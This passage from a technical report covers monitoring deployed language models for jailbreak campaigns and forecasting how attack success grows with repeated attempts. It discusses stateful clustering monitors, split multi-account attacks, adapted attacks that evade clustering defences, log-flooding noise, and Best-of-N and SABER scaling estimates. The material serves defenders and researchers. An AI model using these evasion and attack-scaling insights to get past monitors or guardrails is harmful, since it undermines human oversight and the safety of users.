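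The monitor tended to detect a new method better the more it differed from the most similar known one, with a correlation of 0.98 across the eleven methods. The monitor is therefore likely to miss a variation on a familiar attack, even one that works better than the original.

The researchers also added each version of the monitor to two existing guardrails and replayed recorded attacks. After an alarm, the system sent every later prompt in the stream for stricter review. This caught 7 to 10 percentage points more of the attacks that had originally succeeded, assuming that the review always prevented the harmful answer. In a separate test on shorter streams, when the 12-prompt version detected a new method, it took about nine prompts on average, so a technique that works on its first few attempts would get through before the alarm.

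CUSUM did badly in the same research. The researchers set its alarm level on short streams, where it seemed to work. On longer test streams, it fired 99.1% of the time when attackers had only switched from one known method to another. After the researchers matched the stream lengths, it detected none of the new methods. A deployer that sets an alarm level from a few days of logs and uses it for months could have the same problem.

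The test streams contained only attacks. A real log also contains ordinary requests, which a deployer would have to filter out before using the monitor. If many remained, the monitor might wrongly flag them as a new attack method.

### Across accounts

An attacker can divide the work among several accounts so that none of them looks suspicious. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, mention a campaign against thirty victims in which attackers split their operation into small tasks that seemed innocent. Anthropic identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. A stateful monitor, which judges a prompt in the light of earlier prompts, could make these connections while an attack is still going on. Theirs has four steps:

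1. Score: a language model rates how suspicious a request is, from 0 to 1, using only the current conversation.
2. Embed: another model converts the conversation into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Conversations with similar content have similar embeddings.
3. Cluster: the monitor compares the embedding with the average embedding of each existing cluster. It adds the conversation to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. Each cluster stores its suspicious conversations, without duplicates.
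4. Escalate: if the request is fairly suspicious, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious conversations, a language model reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier ones. It then decides whether to refuse.

Suppose that a single request is blocked if it scores at least 0.7, and that the monitor escalates a cluster when its five highest scores add up to at least 2.0. If a cluster contains five requests from different accounts, each scoring 0.45, none of them is blocked, but their scores add up to 2.25, so the monitor escalates the cluster. The reviewing model is instructed to treat similar steps in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session.

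Comparing a request with a few cluster averages takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated traffic. They mixed their own distributed attacks on cybersecurity exercises into records of harmless coding and web sessions, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with new harmless traffic. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. For comparison, they also ran the same language model as a standard monitor, which judged each conversation separately.

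| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Harmless conversations refused | Campaigns caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 2.72% | 75.0% |
| 10 | Stateful | 2.35–3.09% | 81.1–87.2% |
| 100 | Standard | 1.47% | 55% |
| 100 | Stateful | 1.47% | 65.8% |

The stateful monitor also detected attacks about 30% earlier. In one comparison under the heavier background traffic, the number of harmful steps before detection fell from 37.2 to 25.4, which is still enough for an attacker to do a lot of damage.

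The researchers report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large. A major AI company probably handles far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so its gain could be smaller than the table shows. All the attacks also came from one system the researchers built, and other attackers may leave fewer similarities for the monitor to find.

Six testers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They could see its scores and clusters, and they made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user identifiers. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks. People developing a jailbreak tend to reuse versions of the same prompt, even after they switch accounts, and these versions end up in the same cluster. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation,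 the rate rose early and then levelled off.

For forecasting, this finding may be more useful than the earlier detection of distributed attacks. When someone reuses a jailbreak, the cluster contains a series of related attempts, so a forecaster can check whether later attempts got further than earlier ones. In a distributed attack, each step may succeed without triggering a guardrail, so there may be no failed attempts to study.

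The testers also found that parts of one attack sometimes landed in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous conversations stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to consult several related clusters at once and remove duplicate entries.

### One attacker or many

A cluster of prompts may come from a coordinated campaign or from unrelated users. If someone posts a jailbreak on a public website, hundreds of strangers may try it, and a clustering monitor would group their prompts together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) studies this ambiguity by comparing two versions of a cluster with identical visible traffic, one produced by a single group that shares its results and the other by independent users. No monitor that relies on the traffic alone can distinguish them.

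Who is behind a cluster of failed attempts can change the forecast, because failures are less reassuring when the attackers are learning from them. Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 failed attempts from 50 accounts. If a single group controls the accounts, its members can share what they learn, but if 50 strangers are copying a public prompt, each has made an average of 20 attempts and may have learned very little.

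A deployer can look for other evidence, such as shared payment details or matching hours of activity. It can also check whether a change in one account's prompts soon appears in another's. If the evidence is inconclusive, the log should record how strong each link is, and the forecaster should calculate the result for both groupings.

The monitor can link only the activity it can observe, so it can miss parts of a campaign that took place in deleted conversations or through other companies.

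### When there is no alarm

Attackers who know about a monitor can adapt to it. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) reports that clustering cut the success rates of two attacks that refine a prompt over many attempts, from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%. But attacks adapted to the monitor succeeded up to 100% of the time.

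A quiet log may therefore mean that nobody is attacking, or that the attacker has learned to avoid the alarm. How reassuring it is depends on the monitor's detection rate, d. Suppose a deployer believes there is a 10% chance that a serious campaign is under way, and that false alarms are rare enough to ignore. If no alarm fires, the chance becomes:

0.1(1 − d) / (0.1(1 − d) + 0.9)

If the monitor detects 65.8% of campaigns, as in the test with heavier traffic, the chance falls to 3.7%. If it detects 12.1%, like the conversation monitor in the audit, the chance falls only to 8.9%. If the attacker has adapted so that the monitor detects nothing, the chance stays at 10%. The most capable attackers are probably also the most likely to adapt, so a detection rate from tests with standard attacks will make silence look more reassuring than it is. Testers who know how the monitor works and try to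 avoid it will give a more useful rate.

Attackers can also add noise to a log. A flood of crude prompts would raise the number of blocks without bringing a breach closer, and reviewers kept busy by it might miss a smaller series of prompts that was making progress.

The number of logged blocks can fall because an attack has worked. Suppose the attacker in the hourly example found a successful prompt in the fifth hour and used only that prompt from then on. The classifier wouldn't flag it, so blocks would return to about 22 an hour and S would fall by 3 every hour. When blocks drop suddenly after a long rise, a deployer should search the unflagged traffic from the same accounts before concluding that the attacker has given up.

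## How the chance of success grows with repeated attempts

An attacker whose prompt fails can try again, so a forecaster needs to know how the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. The simplest calculation assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. This is a useful starting point, but it can be badly wrong when some requests are much harder to get past the guardrail than others.

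### Equal and independent attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before. The chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 50% after 69 attempts, about 60% after 90 and about 98% after 400.

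The hazard is the chance that the next attempt succeeds, given that all earlier ones failed. Under this formula, the hazard is constant. After 400 failures, the next attempt still has a 1% chance of succeeding, so a forecaster who already knew p would learn nothing from the failures.

The formula fits best when an attacker repeatedly sends the same prompt to a model that samples its answers randomly. It doesn't fit a classifier that always returns the same result for the same text. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that it may not describe attackers who adapt or requests that differ in difficulty.

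### Requests of unequal difficulty

Suppose testers try 100 harmful requests. For 10 of them, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and the other 90 never succeed. The average success rate per attempt is 1%, the same as if every request had a 1% chance. But ASR@N, the share of requests with at least one success in N attempts, levels off at 10% here, whereas it would approach 100% if every request had a 1% chance.

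| Attempts at each request | ASR@N if all 100 requests have p = 1% | ASR@N if 10 requests have p = 10% and 90 have p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 90 | 60% | 10% |
| 400 | 98% | 10% |

The correct method is to calculate 1 − (1 − p)^N for each request and then average the results. Putting the average p into the formula always overstates ASR@N when difficulties vary and N is more than one, because extra attempts on an easy request are mostly wasted. The average also hides how exposed the easy requests are. In this example, attacks succeed on about nine of the ten easy requests within 22 attempts each.

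If an attacker picks one of the 100 requests at random, the first attempt has a 1% chance of success. After 20 failures, the request is probably one of the 90 that never succeed, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds is only about 0.13%. The chance falls because the failures are evidence of which kind of request this is, not because the guardrail has become stronger.

Nobody can confirm that p is exactly zero, because a request with p = 1 in 100,000 would almost certainly fail in all 400 attempts too.

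### How exponential curves add up to a power law

For a single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. When researchers average over many requests, they often find that this chance falls much more slowly, following a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how exponential declines for individual requests can produce a power law in the average.

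In a hypothetical set of 160 requests, 80 have a chance of success per attempt, p, of 10%, 40 have p = 1%, 20 have p = 0.1%, 10 have p = 0.01%, 5 have p = 0.001%, and the last 5 are harder still. The number of requests halves with each tenfold drop in p.

| Attempts at each request | Requests expected to be still unbroken |
|---|---|
| 10 | 104 |
| 100 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 13 |

Making ten times as many attempts halves the number of requests on which every attack has failed. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. But the easier requests are broken first, leaving a smaller and much harder group, so the attacker's average success rate rises slowly and steadily.

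Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose that, for p close to zero, the density of requests with success probability p is about C × p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. Then for large N:

−log(ASR@N) ≈ C × Γ(b) × N^(−b)

Here Γ(b) is the gamma function, whose value depends only on b. When ASR@N is close to 100%, the left side is almost equal to the share of requests still unbroken. When b is small, very hard requests are relatively common, so the attacker progresses slowly. In the example, b is about 0.3, because 10^(−0.3) is about one half. The converse has also been proved under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law, the difficulties must have this shape near zero.

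In data from repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 requests, the success rate for each request followed an exponential curve, as expected from the explanation, while the average followed a power law for most models. Llama 3 8B was the exception. Its average success rate rose faster than any power law because the attack succeeded on every request within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the curve.

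The hardest requests determine the long-run curve, but testers can measure them least well. If 1,000 attempts at a request all fail, the chance of success per attempt, p, could be 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 5 million. Schaeffer and colleagues deal with this by fitting a distribution of difficulties across requests, so their estimate for the hardest ones depends partly on the type of distribution they choose.

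### The Best-of-N experiments

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) collected the data for *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which established this kind of forecast. They tried each of 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times, varying each attempt at random, for example by changing which letters were capitalized. An automated judge assessed the responses, and people checked every apparent success. A response counted as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

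The attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models replaced both long ago, so how the success rate grows with repeated attempts is now more useful than the percentages themselves. Sending each request to Claude once, unchanged, succeeded 0.6% of the time. The success rate rose to 41% with 100 varied attempts per request and to 78% with 10,000.

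Hughes and colleagues fitted the results with a power law:

−log(ASR@N) = aN^(−b)

A curve fitted to the last two Claude figures has *a* ≈ 3.2 and *b* ≈ 0.28, and it gives a 62% chance of success at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000. If a forecaster instead assumed that all requests were equally difficult and chose *p* to match the 41% at 100 attempts, the formula would give more than 99% at 1,000.

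The researchers then tested the power law as a forecast by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the success rate at 10,000 for text, or 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points. For models with a high final success rate, the forecasts were consistently too low, which is more dangerous for a deployer than forecasts that are too high.

This was a favourable test because the attack, the model and the requests all stayed the same, and the forecast extended to only ten times as many attempts as the data. Hughes and colleagues also estimated the curves by repeatedly shuffling the recorded attempts. Shuffling is reasonable for an attack that doesn't adapt to earlier failures, but it would erase any sign that a human attacker was improving.

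The stopping rule also distorted some of the curves. Once the judge reported a success on a request, the attack made no further attempts on it. If a person later rejected that success, the request counted as unbroken without having received its full 10,000 attempts. The curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 levelled off partly for this reason, and a forecaster could have mistaken the plateau for a limit on what the attack could achieve. A deployer that bans an account after a false alarm creates the same kind of gap in its own data.

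### What one success or failure says about a prompt

Successful prompts worked only about 20% of the time overall when Hughes and colleagues sent them again. The rate was 30% for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. Text prompts worked again 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that the model produces the prohibited output when it answers that prompt once. If this is 30%, a single attempt fails 70% of the time, but three attempts have about a 66% chance of at least one success. A log of failures may therefore contain a working jailbreak that the attacker abandoned after one unlucky attempt. Someone else who copied the prompt could succeed with it.

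Randomness in the models' answers only partly explained the attack's success. After 500 text attempts on the strongest models from three companies, varied prompts had succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as unchanged ones. Even with the models set to choose their most likely answer, the full attack's success rate on text fell by no more than 27.7 percentage points, and by as little as 0.7. The random changes were evidently finding prompts with a higher elicitation probability than the original request.

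Some requests were harder than others on nearly every model. The rank correlation between models was typically 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order of difficulty. It was weaker, between 0.3 and 0.5, for a model trained with circuit breaking, a different kind of safety training. A deployer could therefore use tests on an older model to guess which requests are most exposed on a new one, but not how many attempts they would take, because that number varied a lot between models.

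A better technique can make an existing curve obsolete. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 randomly changed attempts per request to reach a 74% success rate. Combining the random changes with another known attack reduced that number to 274. A forecast fitted to the first attack would have been accurate only for attackers who kept using it.

### The dispute over the shape of the curve

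Researchers disagree about whether the power law continues as the number of attempts grows. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that it depends on how strong the attack is compared with the model's safety training. Their formula for large N is:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

If μ is zero, the share of unbroken requests falls as a power law in the number of attempts, with exponent ν. If μ is positive, the share eventually shrinks exponentially. μ is positive when even the hardest request has some minimum chance of success on each attempt. If that minimum were 0.1%, the exponential term alone would divide the unbroken share by about 22,000 after 10,000 attempts.

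They tested this by adding adversarial text to harmful requests. Without the added text, the chance of success grew slowly, as a power law predicts. With the text, results for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, clearly departed from the power law, while those for a stronger GPT model stayed close to it. They conclude that when a strong attack is used on a weak model, no request remains almost perfectly safe.

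Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, rejects both the fixed power law and this explanation of the exponential growth. He borrows a model from physics in which each request has a barrier that the attack must cross, and each variation of the prompt adds a random barrier of its own. The chance that a particular prompt succeeds is:

p = e^(−α − η/T)

Here α depends on the request, η depends on the variation, and T is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. When the logarithm of each request's success rate is averaged over variations, the values across requests roughly follow a bell curve. A bell curve contains fewer extremely hard requests than a power law requires, so the exponent slowly rises as N grows. In Biroli's main measurements, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

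He attributes the exponential growth to the limited number of requests in the test. Once every request except the hardest has fallen, the average simply follows that request's own exponential curve:

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − p_h)^N / P

Here p_h is the success probability of the hardest request and P is the number of requests. Biroli checked this by drawing random subsets of his 400 requests. The switch to exponential growth came later in larger subsets, as his explanation predicts.

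Both formulas can be correct for the same data, because any finite list of breakable requests has a hardest one. The disagreement is about what causes the switch. Repeating the attacks by Halder and colleagues with many more requests would help to settle this. If the switch came much later, the size of the test would be the better explanation. Biroli's subsets are good evidence about his own data, but he did not run Halder's attacks.

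The cause matters to a deployer because attackers can choose requests that were not in the test. If the exponential growth comes from a short list of requests, a forecaster who applies it to others will expect the guardrail to fail sooner than it does. Keeping the exponent of the power law fixed when it actually rises with N leads to the opposite error, which could explain why the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were too low for the most vulnerable models.

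Biroli also compared his model's forecasts with those of two other methods. He fitted his model to at most 100 variations of each prompt and predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, his predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The method in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which uses a Beta distribution to describe the requests' difficulties, was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2. A plain power law was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and the judge.

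These results favour a changing exponent, but they come from language models with only 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most experiments added random noise to the language model's internal representation of the prompt, which a customer of a commercial service can't do. A check with altered characters gave a similar pattern. The main judge was also unreliable. On one language model, people agreed with only 14% of the responses it judged harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. The forecasts remained accurate with the stricter judge. Biroli doesn't claim that the forecasting model describes attackers who revise their prompts after each refusal.

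Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran propose a third curve, a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then levels off. They measure the attacker's effort in computation instead of attempts, so they can compare methods that use very different amounts of it per prompt. A curve that levels off below 100% would imply that some requests never get past the guardrail, however long the attack continues, whereas a power law implies that every request eventually does. Both curves may fit the data from a few hundred attempts.

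The equal-attempts formula still applies to one fixed prompt if the answers are independent. The dispute is about averages over many requests, and it matters most when a forecast covers far more attempts than the log contains.

### Attackers who use feedback

Many attackers read the response and revise the prompt, so their attempts aren't independent. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. In one method, an attacking model wrote several prompts at each step, kept the most promising and revised them, for up to three steps.

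More than half of the successes came at the first step: 247 of 477 against Fable 5, and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. If each step had been equally likely to succeed, the first would have produced only about a third. Against Fable 5, the first step succeeded on about 3.2% of requests, and the next two together succeeded on about 3.0% of the remaining requests, so the average chance of success per step roughly halved. These rates are approximate because the total of 477 is higher than the 393 jailbreaks that Franco's panel of judges confirmed for this method.

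The easiest requests succeed first, leaving the harder ones for later steps, so the overall hazard can fall even if the attacker's prompts improve at every step. Front-loading therefore doesn't show that the attacker failed to learn. Franco concludes that further iterations bring diminishing returns, but a three-step search can't show what would happen in a campaign lasting weeks.

The type of attack mattered far more than the number of attempts. Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, succeeded 17 times in 46,956 attempts against Fable 5. The step-by-step search succeeded in 393 of 7,826 runs, although each run could involve many prompts. If a forecaster pooled the two methods, the resulting success rate would not be accurate for either one.

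The curve can also change with a new version of the model, so a deployer should not assume that a curve fitted to the old version still holds. A single persuasive rewording, with no feedback, succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacking model for the second test, which may explain some of the increase.

Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, ran a longer search, with up to 100 attempts at each of 50 requests. Their system scored every answer from 0 to 5 for harm and used the higher-scoring attempts as models for new ones, so near misses helped guide the search. On the small model qwen3-8B, it got a score of at least 4, meaning a nearly complete harmful answer, for every request within 10 attempts. On gpt-oss:120B, the most resistant of the four models tested, it reached that score for 40% of the requests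 within 10 attempts, 74% within 50 and 90% within 100.

They describe this as rapidly diminishing returns. But the number of new successes is a poor measure of diminishing returns, because fewer requests remain to be broken as attempts continue. The table converts their figures for gpt-oss:120B into an average hazard per attempt among the requests still unbroken at the start of each period.

| Attempts | New requests broken, score of 4 or 5 | Average hazard | New requests broken, score of 5 only | Average hazard |
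|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 20 of 50 | 5.0% | 14 of 50 | 3.2% |
| 11–50 | 17 of 30 | 2.1% | 9 of 36 | 0.7% |
| 51–100 | 8 of 13 | 1.9% | 13 of 27 | 1.3% |

Under the looser standard, the hazard fell after the first 10 attempts and then hardly changed. For the most harmful answers, it was higher in the last 50 attempts than in the 40 before them. A search that was learning from earlier attempts would be expected to produce this rise, but the numbers are small enough for chance to explain it. A deployer that treated the first 50 failures as proof of safety would have been wrong about nearly half of the 27 requests that had not yet succeeded.

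### Why a single-attempt score is not enough

Some developers now publish attack success rates for several different numbers of attempts. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results from the security company Gray Swan. The results were for prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, but the same statistical reasoning applies.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Prediction from equal attempts | Prediction from a power law through the first two results |
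|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 68% |

The equal-attempts formula is fairly accurate at 10 attempts and very inaccurate at 100. The power law comes much closer, but it needs two results to fit, so customers can't fit it if all they have is a developer's published single-attempt score.

The chance of success also depends on the setting. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reported no successful injections in 200 attempts when the model was writing code. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, the chance of success was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% for at least one success in 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. A deployer that offers both uses needs a separate curve for each.

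VentureBeat later compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, including system cards from April and May 2026. Only Anthropic showed how the success of prompt injections rose with the number of attempts. OpenAI's later figures for GPT-6 Astra cover repeated attempts at jailbreaks, not prompt injections.

A guardrail with a better single-attempt score can do worse against an attacker who keeps trying. Zhang and colleagues compared SAGE, the self-assessment defence, with a separate classifier on Gemma-2-9B, making 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests.

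| Defence | Single attempts stopped | Successful attempts, approximately | Requests broken within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 99.8% | 20 of 10,000 | 12 of 100 |
| Separate classifier | 95.6% | 440 of 10,000 | 10 of 100 |

SAGE let through far fewer attempts than the classifier, but they were spread over more requests. The 12 requests on which SAGE failed had fewer than two successful attempts each on average, compared with about 44 for each request on which the classifier failed. An attacker needs only one success per request, so further successes on the same request make little difference.

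The researchers attribute SAGE's weakness to using the same model to assess a request and to answer it. The assessment varies at random along with the answer, so each new attempt is another chance for the assessment to fail. They recommend a separate check that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt. An attacker can still change the prompt until it passes the check. The researchers did not measure how much delay the check would add or how many requests it would wrongly refuse.

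Single-attempt scores can also exaggerate the difference between attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B without a defence, Zhang and colleagues found that disguising requests as computer code succeeded in about 50% of attempts, while random character changes succeeded in 11%. Within 100 attempts, the code disguise succeeded on 95% of requests and the character changes on 89%. The code disguise needed far fewer attempts, but a guardrail that allowed 100 attempts would have been nearly as exposed to the character changes.

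A deployer that has saved every attempt can calculate the whole curve without assuming a power law. Suppose it has M independent attempts at one request, of which k succeeded. If it picked N of them at random, the chance of including at least one success would be:

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

Here C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N attempts from M. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 10 attempts is about 19%. Averaging this chance over all requests gives ASR@10, and repeating the calculation for other values of N gives the rest of the curve.

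The calculation works only up to M, the number of attempts in the data. It also assumes that testers kept going after the first success, but a real attacker may stop, or the deployer may close the account. Tests on a copy of the system avoid this problem because testers can make the same number of attempts at every request.

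## Forecasting when some logged attempts have succeeded

Suppose a deployer has made 100 attempts at each of 200 harmful requests, and at least one attempt has succeeded for 60 of the requests. ASR@100 is 30%. To forecast ASR@1000, the deployer has to estimate how hard the other 140 requests are.

A naive method treats each request's observed success rate as exact. A request with 2 successes in 100 attempts gets p = 2%, and one with no successes gets p = 0. The forecast is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over all requests. Each of the 140 unbroken requests contributes 0 at every N, so the forecast can never exceed 30%.

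Feng and colleagues introduced SABER (scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk) in January 2026. It uses the spread of difficulty across all the requests to estimate how many of those that have failed so far would succeed with more attempts.

### The procedure

The deployer starts by counting the attempts, n_i, and the successes, k_i, for each request i. It then looks for a Beta distribution that fits these counts. This is a curve describing how common each success probability p is among the requests, with a height proportional to:

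p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

The average of p is α/(α + β). The parameter α controls how many requests have a p close to zero. When α is near zero, a large share of requests are almost unbreakable. α is also the exponent b in the power law that Schaeffer and colleagues derived. β controls the other end of the curve, and a large β means that few requests are easy to break.

For given values of α and β, the probability of seeing k_i successes in n_i attempts is:

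C(n_i, k_i) × B(k_i + α, n_i − k_i + β) / B(α, β)

Here B is the beta function, which any statistics package can calculate. A maximum likelihood fit finds the α and β that maximize the product of these probabilities over all the requests. Because the formula includes the number of attempts, 1,000 failures count as stronger evidence of difficulty than 10 failures. The naive method would estimate p as zero in both cases.

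The last step extends the curve from n attempts to a larger number, N:

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Here 1 − ASR@n is the share of requests still unbroken after n attempts, and (n/N)^α is the factor by which that share shrinks between attempt n and attempt N. Feng and colleagues call this the anchored version because it starts from an observed point. They have also released a Python package that takes the two counts for each request and returns a forecast, an interval and the number of attempts needed to reach a target.

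### A worked example

In the example above, n is 100 and ASR@100 is 30%. Suppose the fit gives α = 0.4. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts multiplies the unbroken share by (1/10)^0.4, or about 0.40, which lowers it from 70% to about 28%. ASR@1000 is therefore about 72%.

A deployer may instead want to know how many attempts it would take to reach a target share τ. Rearranging the formula gives:

N = n × ((1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ))^(1/α)

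For a target of 95%, this is 100 × 14^2.5, or about 73,000 attempts at each request. If α were 0.2, ASR@1000 would be about 56%, and reaching 95% would take about 54 million attempts.

A larger α therefore means faster growth from the same starting point. Feng and colleagues state the opposite when they explain the inverse formula, but that contradicts their own equation.

The fit also produces a standard error for α. The 95% confidence interval for α extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, and putting its two ends into the formula gives an interval for ASR@N. If α is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.05, the interval for ASR@1000 is 65% to 78%. The interval for the number of attempts needed to reach an ASR of 95% is about 20,000 to 620,000, so the forecast of attempts is much less certain than the forecast of the success rate.

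Even these intervals are too narrow, because calculating them assumes that the observed 30% is exact and that a Beta distribution is the right shape. A different sample of 200 requests could easily have given 27% or 33%.

Testing more requests reliably narrows the interval, because quadrupling the number of requests halves the standard error. Making more attempts at each request helps less after a point. In a simulation with 159 requests, 50 attempts per request gave almost as good an estimate as 1,000.

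### When few requests have fallen

The short formula works only if the curve already follows a power law by attempt n, which requires β to be small compared with n. In the twelve combinations that Feng and colleagues tested, β ranged from 0.4 to 16. The worked example falls outside that range, because a Beta distribution with α = 0.4 gives an ASR@100 of 30% only when β is about 70.

Feng and colleagues correct for such cases by replacing n with n + c and N with N + c, where c = β + (α − 1)/2. The table applies this correction to the worked example and to a much stronger guardrail, with each β chosen to match the ASR@100 shown.

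| ASR@100 | α | ASR@1000, short formula | ASR@1000, corrected | Attempts for 95%, short formula | Attempts for 95%, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4 | 72% | 66% | 73,000 | 124,000 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 56% | 54% | 54 million | 65 million |
| 1% | 0.4 | 61% | 9% | 174,000 | 7 million |

In the last row, the short formula predicts that a 1% success rate will rise to 61% after ten times as many attempts. It would predict almost the same rate if no request had been broken. A deployer whose guardrail rarely fails should use the corrected version and expect a wide interval for α, because two broken requests out of 200 give little information about the other 198.

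### How accurate the forecasts were

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection. They used three attacks: random character changes, a model trained to append adversarial text to a request, and a model trained to rewrite requests. The targets were Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, and two judges scored the responses, which made twelve combinations of attack, target and judge.

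For each combination, the researchers made 10,000 attempts at every request to establish the true curve. They then forecast ASR@1000 using only a random sample of 100 of those attempts per request. The average error was 1.66 percentage points for SABER and 12.04 for the naive method.

SABER's largest error was 6 points, for random character changes against GPT-4.1-mini as scored by one of the judges. This attack broke 88.6% of requests within 1,000 attempts, while SABER's forecast was 82.5% and the naive forecast was 67.0%. SABER's forecasts were too low in nine of the twelve combinations and too high in two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a deployer, but have not explained it.

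The fitted α also explained why one attack overtook another. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the adversarial endings succeeded more often than the character changes on a single attempt, but by attempt 15 the character changes had succeeded on more requests. With the HarmBench judge, α was 0.16 for the endings and 0.37 for the character changes. By attempt 1,000, the endings had succeeded on 75% of requests and the character changes on 93%.

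The guardrails in these tests were weak. The lowest true ASR@1000 in the twelve combinations was 72%, and in eight it was above 92%, so a forecast for those eight could not be too high by more than 8 percentage points. The tests don't show how accurate SABER would be on a system where 1,000 attempts per request succeed on only 2% of requests.

The inverse formula has had an even easier test. Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict how many it would take for attacks to succeed on 95% of requests.

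| Attack and target | Predicted attempts | Actual attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Character changes, Llama-3.1-8B | 466 | 484 |
| Rewritten requests, Llama-3.1-8B | 382 | 320 |
| Rewritten requests, GPT-4.1-mini | 197 | 223 |

These targets were at most two and a half times as far out as the data, so the results don't support forecasting a figure like 73,000 attempts from a log of 100 attempts per request, let alone 54 million.

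An obvious alternative to SABER is to fit a straight line to the observed curve on logarithmic scales, as Hughes and colleagues did. SABER's anchored version had smaller errors in the settings where Feng and colleagues compared the two. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had already proposed a similar Beta fit and explained that a standard line fit wrongly treats the points on the curve as independent and equally noisy. The points all come from the same attempts, and some are much noisier than others.

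The early slope of the curve can also differ from the later slope. Suppose most requests are moderately hard and a few are extremely hard. The share of unbroken requests falls steeply while the moderately hard ones are being broken, then slowly once only the hardest remain. A line fitted to the steep part would forecast far too many breaches, and some of the line forecasts that Kazdan and colleagues examined went above 100%. Their Beta fit was the most accurate on jailbreaks and on mathematics and programming problems, where the same statistics describe how often repeated attempts find a correct answer.

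### Uneven and partial records

In a real log, one request may have three attempts and another 300. To imitate this, Feng and colleagues gave each request a random number of attempts between 1 and 100, averaging about 50, and forecast ASR@200.

Uneven counts leave no single n at which every request has had the same number of attempts, so the anchored version has no natural starting point. Feng and colleagues used a version that needs only the fitted parameters:

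ASR@N = 1 − (Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)) × N^(−α)

The table gives their results for GPT-4.1-mini.

| Attack | Judge | Actual ASR@200 | SABER | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial endings | HarmBench classifier | 66.9% | 66.6% | 57.0% |
| Adversarial endings | Language model | 62.5% | 63.5% | 52.6% |
| Character changes | HarmBench classifier | 83.3% | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| Character changes | Language model | 76.3% | 70.5% | 56.4% |
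| Rewritten requests | HarmBench classifier | 98.8% | 97.7% | 90.4% |
| Rewritten requests | Language model | 94.6% | 92.8% | 80.2% |

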